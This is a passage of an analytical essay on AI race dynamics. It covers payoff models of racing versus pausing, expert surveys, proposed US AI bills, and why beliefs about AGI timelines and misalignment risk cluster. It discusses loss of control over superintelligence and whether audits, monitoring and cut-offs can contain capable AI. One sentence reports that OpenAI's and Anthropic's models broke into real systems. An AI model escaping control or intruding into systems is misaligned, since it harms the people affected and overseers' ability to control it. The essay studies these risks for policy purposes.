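Critics of a halt to superintelligence often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. Whether this description is right depends on how likely the winner is to lose control of what it builds.

Roussel and colleagues model two states that each either race or pause. A state that pauses keeps developing, but more slowly and with safety first, so it can still win. They assume a 15% risk that a racing winner loses control, and then vary how bad that would be. To see how beliefs about misalignment affect whether states race or pause, we can keep their model and vary the risk instead.

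Suppose the two states are equally capable. If they make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one races, its chance is 81.8%, which is what the model gives when there is little uncertainty about what superintelligence requires. A safe win is worth 1 and losing to the rival is worth 0. If the winner loses control, both states get −1. With a 30% risk, for example, a state that races alone can expect

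0.818 × (0.70 × 1 − 0.30 × 1) = 0.33

The table gives a state's expected payoff for each combination of choices.

| Rival's choice | Own choice | 1% risk | 30% risk | 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Pause | Race | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Race | Pause | 0.17 | −0.06 | −0.23 |
| Race | Race | 0.49 | 0.05 | −0.25 |

When control is easy and the risk is only 1%, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Both states race and end up slightly worse off than if both had paused, as in a prisoner's dilemma. At 30%, the best choice is to do whatever the rival does. This is a *trust dilemma*, in which both states would rather pause, but only if each can be confident that the other will too. At 50%, pausing is the better choice whatever the rival does, because a win is as likely to be a disaster as a prize. With these payoffs, the prisoner's dilemma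 becomes a trust dilemma at a risk of about 19%, and pausing is always the better choice above about 47%.

The thresholds fall quickly if losing control is worse than this. A state that trusts its rival to pause should pause too if

risk × (1 + cost of losing control) ≥ 0.39 × winner's advantage

The table assumes that losing control is as bad as winning is good, a ratio of 1, but the ratio could be much higher. The winner's advantage runs from 0, when coming second is just as good, to 1, when coming second is worth nothing. If the winner takes everything and losing control is ten times as bad as winning is good, a 3.5% risk of losing control is enough for a state to pause if it trusts its rival to pause too. At the 15% risk that Roussel and colleagues assume, the ratio has to reach about 1.6 before that state would pause, and about 8.9 before it would pause even while its rival raced.

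This shows why people with different views of misalignment misunderstand each other when they argue about China. The median sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment put the probability of existential catastrophe at 0.12%. A state that thought racing carried that risk would race unless it considered losing control more than 300 times as bad as winning was good, but it would pause unilaterally if it accepted Christiano's estimate of a 50% risk from the fastest possible development.

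Expecting an intelligence explosion strengthens both the case for racing to build advanced AI and the case against it. If AI can improve itself very quickly, coming second may be worth much less, but the AI may also be harder to control. Two people who both expect an explosion can therefore disagree about whether to race, depending on which effect they think is larger.

The table also assumes that both states see the same risk. If one government put it at 1% and the other at 50%, the first would race while the second paused. Roussel and colleagues leave such differences for later work. They argue that governments increasingly appreciate the danger, citing Biden's order and the declaration about catastrophic AI risks that 28 countries signed at Britain's 2023 summit. But the Pentagon's 2026 strategy treats delay as the greater danger, so the trend is less clear than they suggest.

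In this model, the leading state has less to gain from cutting corners and may choose to pause. If its lead is large, though, the trailing state may see racing as its only chance and take risks that the leader would not.

### The Manhattan Trap and the case for a lead

Katzke and Futerman argue that racing to superintelligence is self-defeating, without estimating how likely anyone is to lose control of it. They start from two assumptions that they think any argument for racing needs: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive.

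On those assumptions, a race could start a war. A system able to defeat nuclear deterrence would threaten every rival's survival, so a rival that expected one would have reason to attack the data centres first. The United States might avoid this danger if its rivals hadn't noticed how important superintelligence was, but then it would have nobody to race against. It could try to hide the project, but Katzke and Futerman doubt that anyone could hide something so large. Its rivals might also hold back because they expected to win, but only if they were so close behind that the United States had no time to spare for safety.

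The assumptions also make loss of control more likely. Rivals could keep up with gradual progress, so a decisive advantage probably requires a very fast jump in ability. Control methods that worked on weaker systems might then fail before anyone could replace them. Even if the United States kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have as great an advantage over other Americans as over foreign armies, which could end the democracy the race was meant to protect.

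Only the argument about loss of control depends on misalignment. Someone who thinks alignment is easy would still have to answer the arguments about war and about power at home.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma and that states could avoid it by agreeing on ways to verify that nobody is building superintelligence. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone is worth 2, racing together is worth 1 and being the only one to hold back is worth 0. (Their printed table gives these values only if the column player's payoff is read first.) The conclusion follows from these numbers, but if racing alone is worth more to each state than mutual restraint, the race is a prisoner's dilemma.

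Another of their examples shows how a rational state could still choose to build superintelligence. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it will build, because 10% is less than 20%. An agreement would change that choice only if it brought the chance of a Chinese project below 10%. The decision in this example therefore depends on how well verification works, and someone who doubts that rival states can coordinate may want to race even if they believe the danger is real.

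Supporters of a national lead focus on that weakness. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, replied to the Future of Life Institute's call for a ban by pointing to Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a plan to develop superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion. According to Roussel and colleagues, the think tank warned that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". This is a good objection to pausing alone, but a weaker one to a verified agreement, since that would also bind Alibaba.

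Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China doesn't yet appear bent on reaching superintelligence first, and that American talk of a race could provoke one. In September 2026, Trump insisted that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If Rendall and colleagues are right, the 20% in the example partly depends on what the United States does. Alibaba's plan is evidence against their view, though a company's ambitions aren't the same as a state's.

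Some arguments for speed avoid the trap. The political scientist Sarah Kreps has argued that faster AGI development could make relations between nuclear powers more stable, and better information might prevent wars that begin with a miscalculation. James Fearon, also a political scientist, expects countermeasures to protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues discuss both views. If Fearon is right, a state could want a general technological lead without threatening anyone's survival. But coming second would then also be much less dangerous, so most of the reason to hurry would disappear.

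The positions also change. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei in 2024 as wanting democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". By autumn 2026 he was urging slower development, with a caveat about China.

### What officials and experts expect

Role-play gives some idea of how people make these choices. In *Intelligence Rising*, players act as the United States, China and large technology companies developing advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports what three lead facilitators learned from 43 games between 2020 and 2024.

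Players found it hard to cooperate, and usually managed it only when a government nationalised companies or formed partnerships with them. Even then, deception was common. Governments made policy slowly and mostly in reaction to events. Companies stressed safety when talking to governments but often gave it a lower priority internally. Races tended to divide the players into national blocs, and the losing side often used force to stop the winner from deploying its system.

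These results suggest that government involvement and international coordination go together, since an AI agreement between states would hardly work if their own companies ignored it. They also support the view that governments respond too slowly when progress is fast. But the designers built the game around a race and wanted to raise awareness of catastrophic risk, so it isn't surprising that players raced and got into trouble. The findings also come from the facilitators' reflections rather than a count of outcomes. Katzke and Futerman cite the same games as evidence that races lead to war, so the two works don't provide independent support for that claim.

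Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed 111 American national security practitioners for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Of these, 87% worked or had worked for the US government. They answered between 30 April and 15 July 2026, before the public learned that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into real systems. The sample may lean towards people who already worried about AI, because the think tank recruited respondents through professional networks and the Future of Life Institute supported the work.

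The median respondent expected AGI, meaning a system with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, in 2032. The median probability respondents gave to AI operating outside human control within ten years was 33%, and the middle half of answers ranged from 15% to 75%. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a press release from the Institute for Security and Technology, misreports this median probability as the share of respondents who expected it to happen.

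Respondents were much less worried about mass death. According to the press release, only 40% gave at least a 5% chance of AI causing a catastrophe that killed 10 million people by 2050. Many apparently think people could lose control of AI without a disaster on that scale. In terms of the race model, they rated the risk as high but the harm as fairly low, which might explain why they didn't all want to slow down. On speed versus safety, 32% leaned towards safety, 29% leaned towards speed and 38% wanted a balance.

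Their views on coordination were also mixed. Sixty-one per cent wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, and only 10% were opposed. But international coordination ranked last among the ways they rated of preventing an AI catastrophe. Forty-four per cent were confident in it, compared with more than 70% for testing AI models. Fifty-four per cent expected AI to make escalation between the United States and China more likely. Someone can support arms control for AI-enabled weapons without supporting limits on AGI, so the 61% may overstate support for an agreement to stop a race.

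The Council on Foreign Relations found even more pessimism about governance when it surveyed foreign policy experts between April and June 2026. More than 80% of its 362 respondents expected AI governance to be more fragmented than coherent in 2035, with full coherence meaning that all major countries follow common, enforced rules. Only 5% thought domestic institutions were keeping up with AI. The largest group thought an agreement between the United States and China was the most likely route to a binding global agreement, and 53% thought a conflict between the two countries would make governance more fragmented.

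The Council on Foreign Relations asked experts what a serious accident would do if it happened. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, write that over 70% called such an accident the most likely trigger for change. That doesn't follow, because an expert could expect an accident to make governance more coherent and still think another trigger more likely.

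### The missing cross-tabulations

Neither survey's published results compare how the same people answered any two of the four questions, so they don't show whether people with short timelines expect more government action, or whether those who see high risk have more faith in coordination. The Council on Foreign Relations breaks down one forecast by age, but this doesn't show how two forecasts are related. It found that 61% of experts aged 35 to 49 expected a few actors to keep control of the most advanced AI, compared with 32% of those aged 65 and over.

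Tkeshelashvili and colleagues compare respondents' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe with the highest chance they thought society should accept. Among the 56 people who gave both figures, 61% put the first at or above the second. That is about 34 of the 111 respondents, though the Institute presents it as a majority of them. Nine of the 34 gave the same range for both answers, so only 25 clearly thought the risk was too high.

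The published totals still limit how the answers could combine. If the same people answered both questions in each pair, at least 41% both expected AGI by 2035 and supported arms control, since 80% held the first view and 61% the second. At least 16% both put the chance of AI operating outside human control at 10% or more and leaned towards speed, since the totals were 87% and 29%. Short timelines are therefore compatible with support for arms control, and seeing a substantial risk of losing control is compatible with wanting to go faster. The totals don't show whether either combination is more common than it would be if the answers were unrelated.

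The Institute has invited researchers to propose further analysis of its survey data. The survey had 111 respondents, close to the 123 needed for a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.25. Further analysis could provide the first direct measure of how timelines relate to support for arms control, at least among American security practitioners.

### Where state action stands in December 2026

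*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares the three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December 2026 to regulate the most advanced AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of AI models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Three proposed U.S. AI laws differ in how much they would require. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities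 grow.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it immediately, they wouldn't apply until the middle of 2028. That would be too late to affect the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher, which Lifland and colleagues expect in 2027. But the median security practitioner expects AGI in 2032, about four years after the measures would start. Two people could therefore agree on everything in the draft and still disagree about whether it was worth supporting, because their timelines differ.

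International efforts are less advanced. On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Governments would still have to put any agreed framework into practice.

Two weeks earlier, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), Google and Meta didn't sign. The United States and China didn't sign either. The Council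 on Foreign Relations' experts thought an agreement between those two countries was the most likely to lead to binding rules.

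## Shared assumptions, selection and deference

Estimates based on Lifland's and McAleese's figures suggest that the link between timing and risk is probably too weak to explain much clustering by itself. But people's answers to two questions can be correlated even if neither question bears on the other. People may have based both answers on one assumption, be in the sample because of their answers, or have taken both answers from someone they trust.

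### From one assumption to four answers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have developed one outlook that answers all four questions. (Prakash Narayanan, who rules out doom, is a different person.) Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society while people stayed in charge.

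They start from the idea that a technology changes the world only when people put it to use, which takes much longer than inventing it. Researchers develop a method, companies turn it into products, people and firms start using the products, and then workplaces and laws adjust. Each stage limits how fast the change can happen. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electricity hardly showed up in productivity figures, because factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines.

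Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades. They think their argument would hold however fast AI methods improved, and they don't predict that research will stall. They don't give a date for AGI. If AGI means a system that can do all economically valuable work, they expect what counts as valuable work to keep changing, because people will shift to tasks that machines can't yet do and those tasks will become the valuable ones.

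Slow adoption also makes Narayanan and Kapoor less worried about misalignment, since it gives organisations time to test a system on small jobs before trusting it with large ones. If a robot sent to buy paperclips "as quickly as possible" ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before anyone let it run a factory. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing, but they think people can use audits, monitoring, limits on access and automatic cut-offs to stop capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power.

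They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning the true risk may be zero and research could show whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. The asteroid was always going to either hit or miss, and further measurements showed which. A 10% chance of nuclear war is different, because further observation is unlikely to settle whether a war will happen.

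On government, Narayanan and Kapoor point to steamboats, mining and aviation, where companies competed by neglecting safety until regulation made them bear the costs. They expect the same approach to work for AI, one industry at a time. They see no straightforward reason for countries to race either, because an unsafe AI product does most of its damage in the country that allowed it. Nuclear power, unlike nuclear weapons, did not lead to an arms race. This is the weakest of the four answers because it leaves out military AI, where the Pentagon's 2026 strategy shows strong pressure to hurry.

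They favour *resilience*, which means preparing society to limit the damage from any shock, for example by securing hospital computers. They oppose *nonproliferation*, which means keeping powerful AI in few hands through licences, export controls or bans on freely downloadable models. They think nonproliferation would fail as models became cheaper to build, and would concentrate power in the meantime.

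These positions depend on more than the assumption of slow change. The answer on misalignment also depends on seeing AI as a tool, and the answer on government depends on the assumption that institutions will cope as they have before. Narayanan and Kapoor also assume that long theoretical arguments deserve little weight, which is why they don't let estimates of the probability of doom decide policy. They think such estimates have no sound basis, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. These assumptions are logically separate, but they all come easily to someone who looks first to the history of earlier technologies.

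Outsiders can already check Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events. On questions from May to August 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters led the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026). The gap had been 20 points in spring 2025. If AI stays at about this level, the prediction will have been right, but if it clearly outperforms such teams, one of Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons for thinking that people can stay in control will be weaker.

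### The opposite starting point

The authors of *AI 2027* start by assuming that AI will automate AI research and that progress will then accelerate dramatically. From there they also reach an answer to each question, usually the opposite one. Scott Alexander, one of the authors, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He disputes six of their claims, which run from the start of their argument to the end:

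- advanced AI will spread slowly;
- AI progress has strict speed limits;
- superintelligence is meaningless or impossible;
- people can control AI well enough without aligning it;
- "speculative" risks form a separate category that deserves lower priority;
- nobody should prepare for risks that are not immediate enough.

The two sides also published a joint statement in Asterisk in November 2025, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work on its own and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply. The *AI 2027* team has since written a sequel, *AI 2040*. Its preferred "Plan A" is a deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to *FP! Week In Review #41* from the newsletter Faster, Please!. The newsletter describes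 the scenario's economics as absurd.

| Question | Narayanan and Kapoor | *AI 2027* authors |
|---|---|---|
| When? | Economic effects over decades, with no date for AGI | Strong AGI around 2030, 2033 or 2035 (three authors' medians in November 2025) |
| Misalignment? | Speculative, and controllable without solving alignment | Solving alignment is extremely important, because other controls will probably fail |
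| Government? | Ordinary regulation of how people use AI, plus resilience | A slowdown across the industry |
| Rival states? | No straightforward reason for a race outside military AI | A deal between the US and China to delay superintelligence |

The last two entries in the right-hand column are recommendations, and the authors may not expect either to happen.

People with different starting assumptions also read the same evidence differently. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. The first figure sounds like rapid adoption, but Narayanan and Kapoor think the second is the one that matters. New data may therefore do little to bring the two sides together.

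### What the two sides agree on

The joint statement lists eleven points of agreement. Both sides accept that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI built and deployed within a decade would not be normal. They agree that alignment is unsolved, that AI shouldn't control critical systems, that developers should be open about their safety measures, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous. The statement grew out of a July 2025 workshop whose participants looked for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none.

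Some of the shared forecasts now look doubtful. Both sides expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science by itself in early 2029, but the Navier–Stokes solution came in September 2026. They also thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, although the *AI 2027* team only barely agreed. The AI Futures Project now estimates a 35–65% chance that a similar milestone, AI that beats top experts at virtually every task, will arrive before 2028. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan told Mounk that he still expects the effects to take decades. The two sides therefore agree less about the next few years than they did in 2025.

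The *AI 2027* team has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for strong AGI was 2028 when the scenario came out in April 2025, and 2030 by November. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved his median for a narrower milestone, the full automation of coding, from late 2029 to mid-2028. When their forecasts were at their latest, he and his co-authors still called alignment extremely important. Their concern seems to come from how they think superhuman AI would behave, so it doesn't change each time their dates do.

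### How tightly the answers fit together

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor warned in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that people who mix the two outlooks risk contradicting themselves. They added that if they themselves are wrong, they are probably "wrong wholesale" rather than slightly wrong.

This connects how beliefs cluster across people with how events depend on each other in one person's forecast. Someone who is unsure whether AI is a normal technology should treat the four questions as linked, because evidence against that view on one question would count against it on the others. This reason doesn't apply to someone who is certain of the view. The two towns of voters in the election example differed in the same way.

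But the same article says that the economic and safety arguments are largely separate once a reader accepts a few basic premises. The economic argument is that businesses adopt new tools slowly, and the safety argument is that people can control AI without aligning it. A reader can therefore coherently accept one and reject the other.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan describe the position of the journalist Derek Thompson, who agrees that AI will change the job market slowly but thinks its dangers could justify extraordinary government powers, including restrictions on what companies may release. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that slow adoption offers no protection against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to change how they work. They argue instead that defenders can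 gain more from AI than attackers do if governments invest in resilience. They also concede that the US government has done little of this so far, so they aren't assuming that institutions always cope.

Readers seem to treat the outlook as more of a package than its arguments require. Interest in the original essay surged after GPT-5, released in August 2025, disappointed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor found this strange, because their case never depended on AI's capabilities levelling off. Some readers had apparently assumed that if AI was improving more slowly than they expected, the rest of the outlook must be right too.

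Recursive self-improvement could undermine the whole package. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves it, though in 2025 they thought it was nowhere close. In a July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), Narayanan defended the framework as correct unless there is such a discontinuity. METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at twice its historical rate by November, mostly because of AI, makes "nowhere close" look out of date. It doesn't refute their main claim that the bottlenecks outside the laboratory would remain.

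### Outlooks that fit neither side

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compare three outlooks by analysing one manifesto-like text for each. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects misaligned superintelligence to wipe out humanity, so it calls for international action to halt or strictly control development. The investor Marc Andreessen expects technology to bring abundance and sees regulation as the threat. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) focuses on harm AI already does, such as surveillance, the exploitation of workers and racial bias. It wants the communities most affected to have the power to refuse harmful systems, even when they are technically feasible.

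In each case, a view of what AI is leads to a view of what governments should do, but the three positions don't fall on a single scale. Andreessen and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute agree that AI will transform everything but draw opposite conclusions about risk and regulation. The critics of present harms agree with Andreessen in rejecting predictions of an AI apocalypse, yet many of them want strong regulation, and Oldenburg and Papyshev credit these critics' arguments with influencing the EU's AI Act. Someone's dismissal of takeover risk is therefore weak evidence of their views on government unless we also know why they dismiss it.

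Amber Sinha takes a similar position in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026). He rejects both the panic over rogue AI and the utopian hype, and blames their shared vocabulary. He thinks terms such as "super intelligence", which President Trump proposed in September 2026 as a new name for frontier AI, distort people's understanding and misdirect their concern. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about inequality and concentrated power, but they are more positive than DAIR about AI spreading through the economy.

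This study is limited evidence of clustering because Oldenburg and Papyshev chose well-known texts that set out each position in full, which were bound to look coherent. Nobody knows how many people hold all the views in any of these texts. Oldenburg and Papyshev also claim that all three outlooks treat the future as already fixed, but this fits DAIR poorly, since by their own account DAIR doesn't see AI as inevitable.

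### Who joins the field

Beliefs about AI influence who enters AI safety, and therefore who appears in surveys of the field. Someone who thinks AGI is a century away and harmless will rarely make a career of AI safety. This selection can create a correlation between beliefs in the survey data, or hide one.

Suppose that half of a population expects AGI soon and half expects high risk, with no link between the two beliefs. A quarter of people then hold both, a quarter hold neither, and a quarter hold each belief alone. If everyone with at least one of the beliefs joins the field, a third of members hold both and two-thirds hold each. The correlation among members is the share who hold both beliefs, minus the share expected if the beliefs were unrelated, divided by the variance of either belief:

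r = (1/3 − 2/3 × 2/3) / (2/3 × 1/3) = −0.5

Suppose half of a population expects AGI soon, half sees high risk from it, and the two beliefs are unrelated. Everyone who holds at least one of these beliefs joins a group, and no one else does. Members who expect AGI soon are evenly split on risk, while all members who don't expect it soon see high risk, because otherwise they wouldn't have joined. In a survey of members, short timelines would therefore seem to make people less worried about risk. A survey with equal numbers of members and outsiders would instead show a correlation of +0.25 between the beliefs, because the outsiders hold neither.

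The result depends on who joins. Unrelated beliefs stay unrelated among members only if

(rate for both beliefs) × (rate for neither) = (rate for soon only) × (rate for high risk only)

where each rate is the share of people with those beliefs who join. In the example, the right-hand side is larger, so the correlation is negative. But a danger that is both near and serious is a much stronger reason to change careers than one that is distant, or a technology that is imminent but harmless. Suppose that 20% of people with both beliefs join, along with 2% of those with only one and 1% of those with neither. The correlation among members is then +0.24.

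That is about as strong as the link between early dates and high risk at the February 2026 summit, so selection alone could have produced the link. But if people join because they hold either belief, selection could instead have hidden a stronger link.

Pooling different groups can produce much larger correlations. Suppose that 90% of one group expects AGI soon and 90% expects high risk, while in another group of the same size the figures are 10% and 10%. Within each group, the two beliefs are unrelated. In the first group 81% of people hold both, and in the second 1% do, so the combined share is 41%:

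r = (0.41 − 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.64

Someone's AI timeline shows which group they probably belong to, and so what they probably think about risk. Field's survey pooled groups in this way, but safety researchers were only about a tenth of the sample, so the effect there was much smaller. Pooling also doesn't explain why the groups differ.

Temperament might partly explain why these beliefs cluster. In *Ingroup Deference*, a discussion among effective altruists (a movement in which worries about AI are influential), one commenter thinks that members tend to be more open to science-fiction possibilities even before they have thought much about them. If so, the same openness could lead people to join the movement, expect AGI soon and take the risk of extinction seriously. But this is one person's impression, and testing it would require knowing what people believed before they joined.

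People can also join a camp because of its politics. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, sceptics of catastrophic AI risk came together in 2024, especially while opposing California's AI safety bill. The group included companies protecting their own interests. In Narayanan and Kapoor's experience, many of the scholars and advocates of progress in the group mainly objected that the government was exceeding its legitimate authority. A person could join that group because of their view of government and only later adopt its views on timelines.

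### Taking answers from people one trusts

People can also adopt a package of views from a group or person they trust. In experiments on American voters in 2003, the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen found that people's attitudes to a welfare policy depended almost entirely on which party they thought supported it. Participants denied that their party had influenced them but believed it influenced others.

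People may defer to their own side because they want to be right, although this deference is usually seen as loyalty getting in the way of accuracy. *How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information* (2024) argues that people believe their own side because they infer that it is more likely to be correct. Invented numbers illustrate how this could create a cluster. Suppose half of all experts are well informed and answer any yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, while the rest guess. Someone who feels certain that AGI will arrive soon meets one expert who agrees and one who doesn't. That person should give a 64% chance that the first expert is well informed and a 17% chance that the second is.

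Now the two experts disagree about whether rival states could sign a treaty, an unrelated question on which this person has no opinion. Considering each expert separately, the person should expect the first to be right about 76% of the time and the second about 57%, and so will side with the first. Someone equally certain that AGI is far off will side with the second. Both people reason sensibly from their starting beliefs, and their views on treaties are now correlated with their views on timelines.

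The commenter on *Ingroup Deference* reasons similarly about AI. If effective altruists took strange possibilities seriously early on, and such possibilities have increasingly come true, their record is a reason to trust them on other questions. Both camps in the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment also gave extra weight to their own kind of experts, though they may not have simply copied those experts' views.

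### When a package of beliefs is a reason for doubt

In *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?* (2020), the philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi argues that people who hold all their political party's views should be less sure of them. Joshi uses a survey of 406 Americans on nine issues, including abortion, gun control and the minimum wage. The claims that the minimum wage should be raised and that the police treat African Americans unfairly have no obvious connection, yet agreement with the two had a correlation of 0.44. A single left–right dimension accounted for 44% of the variation across all nine issues.

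Joshi compares this with a hard physics exam taken by physicists and members of the public. The physicists' answers would cluster around the truth, while other people's guesses would scatter. American politics, however, has two clusters. If one side is right about every issue that divides them, the other must be wrong about every one, which is worse than guessing. One basic mistake could cause many errors on related questions, as when an engineer uses the wrong figure for the Moon's gravity throughout a calculation. But Joshi finds it hard to see what would lead someone to the wrong answer on many unrelated questions. More likely, neither side is right about everything, and both have acquired some of their views in ways that have little to do with truth.

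Joshi argues that lower intelligence would not explain why one side is consistently wrong, because it should make people's answers random. A shared value doesn't explain why views cluster either, since two people who both want above all to help the poorest can disagree about the minimum wage if one believes it destroys jobs. But Joshi exempts people whose views do follow from one principle, such as some libertarians and Marxists. They may be wrong about the principle, but the fact that their views go together is no extra reason for doubt.

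Brian Hedden, also a philosopher, thinks that being in a cluster can be evidence that your beliefs are true. In *The Rational Partisan*, he imagines a large population in which some people think for themselves and are somewhat better than chance on every question, while others copy all the answers of a randomly chosen leader. Suppose there are ten yes-or-no questions, and each independent thinker has a 60% chance of getting any one right. Only 0.6% of them will get all ten right, but every other set of answers will be even rarer. So the independent thinkers' most common set of answers is the true one, and any other cluster consists of people following a leader who made mistakes.

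If there are two clusters and nothing else distinguishes them, a person at the centre of one has about a 50% chance of being right about everything, up from 0.6%. But on any question that divides the clusters, that person's confidence should fall from 60% to about 50%. Hedden and Joshi therefore disagree less than they seem to, because without further evidence about a disputed issue, both would advise a partisan to become less sure of it.

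Hedden also objects that the losing side need not be worse than guessing overall. Liberals and conservatives agree on many things, such as that slavery should be illegal, and their agreement is why nobody counts these as political issues.

A cluster of this kind is not necessarily a correlation across people. If everyone thinks independently and is equally good at every question, one of a person's answers does nothing to help predict another, even though the true set is the most common. A correlation appears if some people are better informed than others. With half the population right 90% of the time and half guessing, 70% of all answers are correct and 53% of people are right on both of any two questions:

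r = (0.53 − 0.7 × 0.7) / (0.7 × 0.3) = 0.19

Even if the informed half were always right, the correlation would be only a third. Differences in knowledge can therefore explain a modest correlation between unrelated questions, but not one as large as the 0.64 in the example of the two pooled groups.

Neither philosopher discusses AI, but Joshi says his argument applies wherever people polarise on enough unrelated issues. Only four questions about AI are at issue, and some are related, so his argument gives only a weak reason to distrust someone with a typical set of answers. Narayanan and Kapoor can claim his exemption to the extent that their answers follow from one view of how technology affects society. Since they say their economic and safety arguments are mostly separate, the exemption may not cover both.

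### How data could separate the explanations

Selection is the easiest explanation to test. Researchers could ask the same questions of a random sample of adults or of machine-learning researchers, and compare the correlation with the one among people who work on AI safety. A fellowship could do even better by surveying all its applicants, including those it rejects, before the programme starts. If early dates and high risk estimates already go together among the applicants, the programme's admissions decisions and teaching can't have caused the correlation. The random sample would still be necessary, because the applicants chose to apply.

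Researchers testing for shared assumptions would have to measure them without mentioning AI. They could ask how long new technologies usually take to change an economy, whether regulators generally keep up, or how far to trust a ten-step argument when every step seems plausible. If these assumptions produce the clusters, the answers should predict people's views on AI, and the correlation between those views should shrink among people who give similar answers. Comparing people within one camp would not be enough, because the correlation could also shrink there if the camp's members were all copying the same leader. Asking about other subjects reduces this problem, because someone who has copied a leader's views on AI is less likely to have also copied the leader's views on, for example, electricity.

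An experiment like Cohen's could test for deference. Researchers could show participants from both camps the same argument that an AI treaty is feasible, but tell half of them that it came from Paul Christiano and the other half that it came from Arvind Narayanan. If the name shifts the two camps' answers in opposite directions, people are deferring to the source. The experiment wouldn't show whether the deference was unreasonable, since people may have good reason to think one source is better informed.

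The pattern of answers might also help distinguish followers from independent thinkers. In Hedden's model, followers copy all of their leader's answers, so many people give identical sets of answers and few give sets that differ by only one or two answers. Such small differences are common among independent thinkers. But Hedden admits that this contrast would disappear if followers copied most of their leader's answers rather than all of them.

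Repeated surveys of the same people could show what changes their beliefs. The Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel could check whether experts who move their AGI dates earlier also raise their risk estimates, and whether they do so after new evidence or after a prominent person speaks. These two influences are hard to separate when they occur close together, as in November 2026, when Christiano's warning in Toronto and METR's report on accelerating progress came eleven days apart. The panel could also ask each expert for two risk estimates, one assuming AGI arrives by 2030 and the other assuming it arrives after 2050. If most experts gave nearly the same estimate for both, but those who expected AGI early gave higher estimates in both cases, then their beliefs could not be clustering because they think the risk depends on when AGI arrives.

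## From a cluster of beliefs to a plan for governing AI

Whatever causes the clusters, people's answers to the four questions influence which policies they support. Maas uses the term *strategic parameters* for the features of the world that determine which policies would be appropriate or workable. In a definition quoted in *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, he adds that different views of these parameters are the key disagreements behind different theories of what to do. Convergence Analysis has tried to work out which governance vision suits each combination of two parameters, timelines and the difficulty of alignment.

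### Three strategies, two axes

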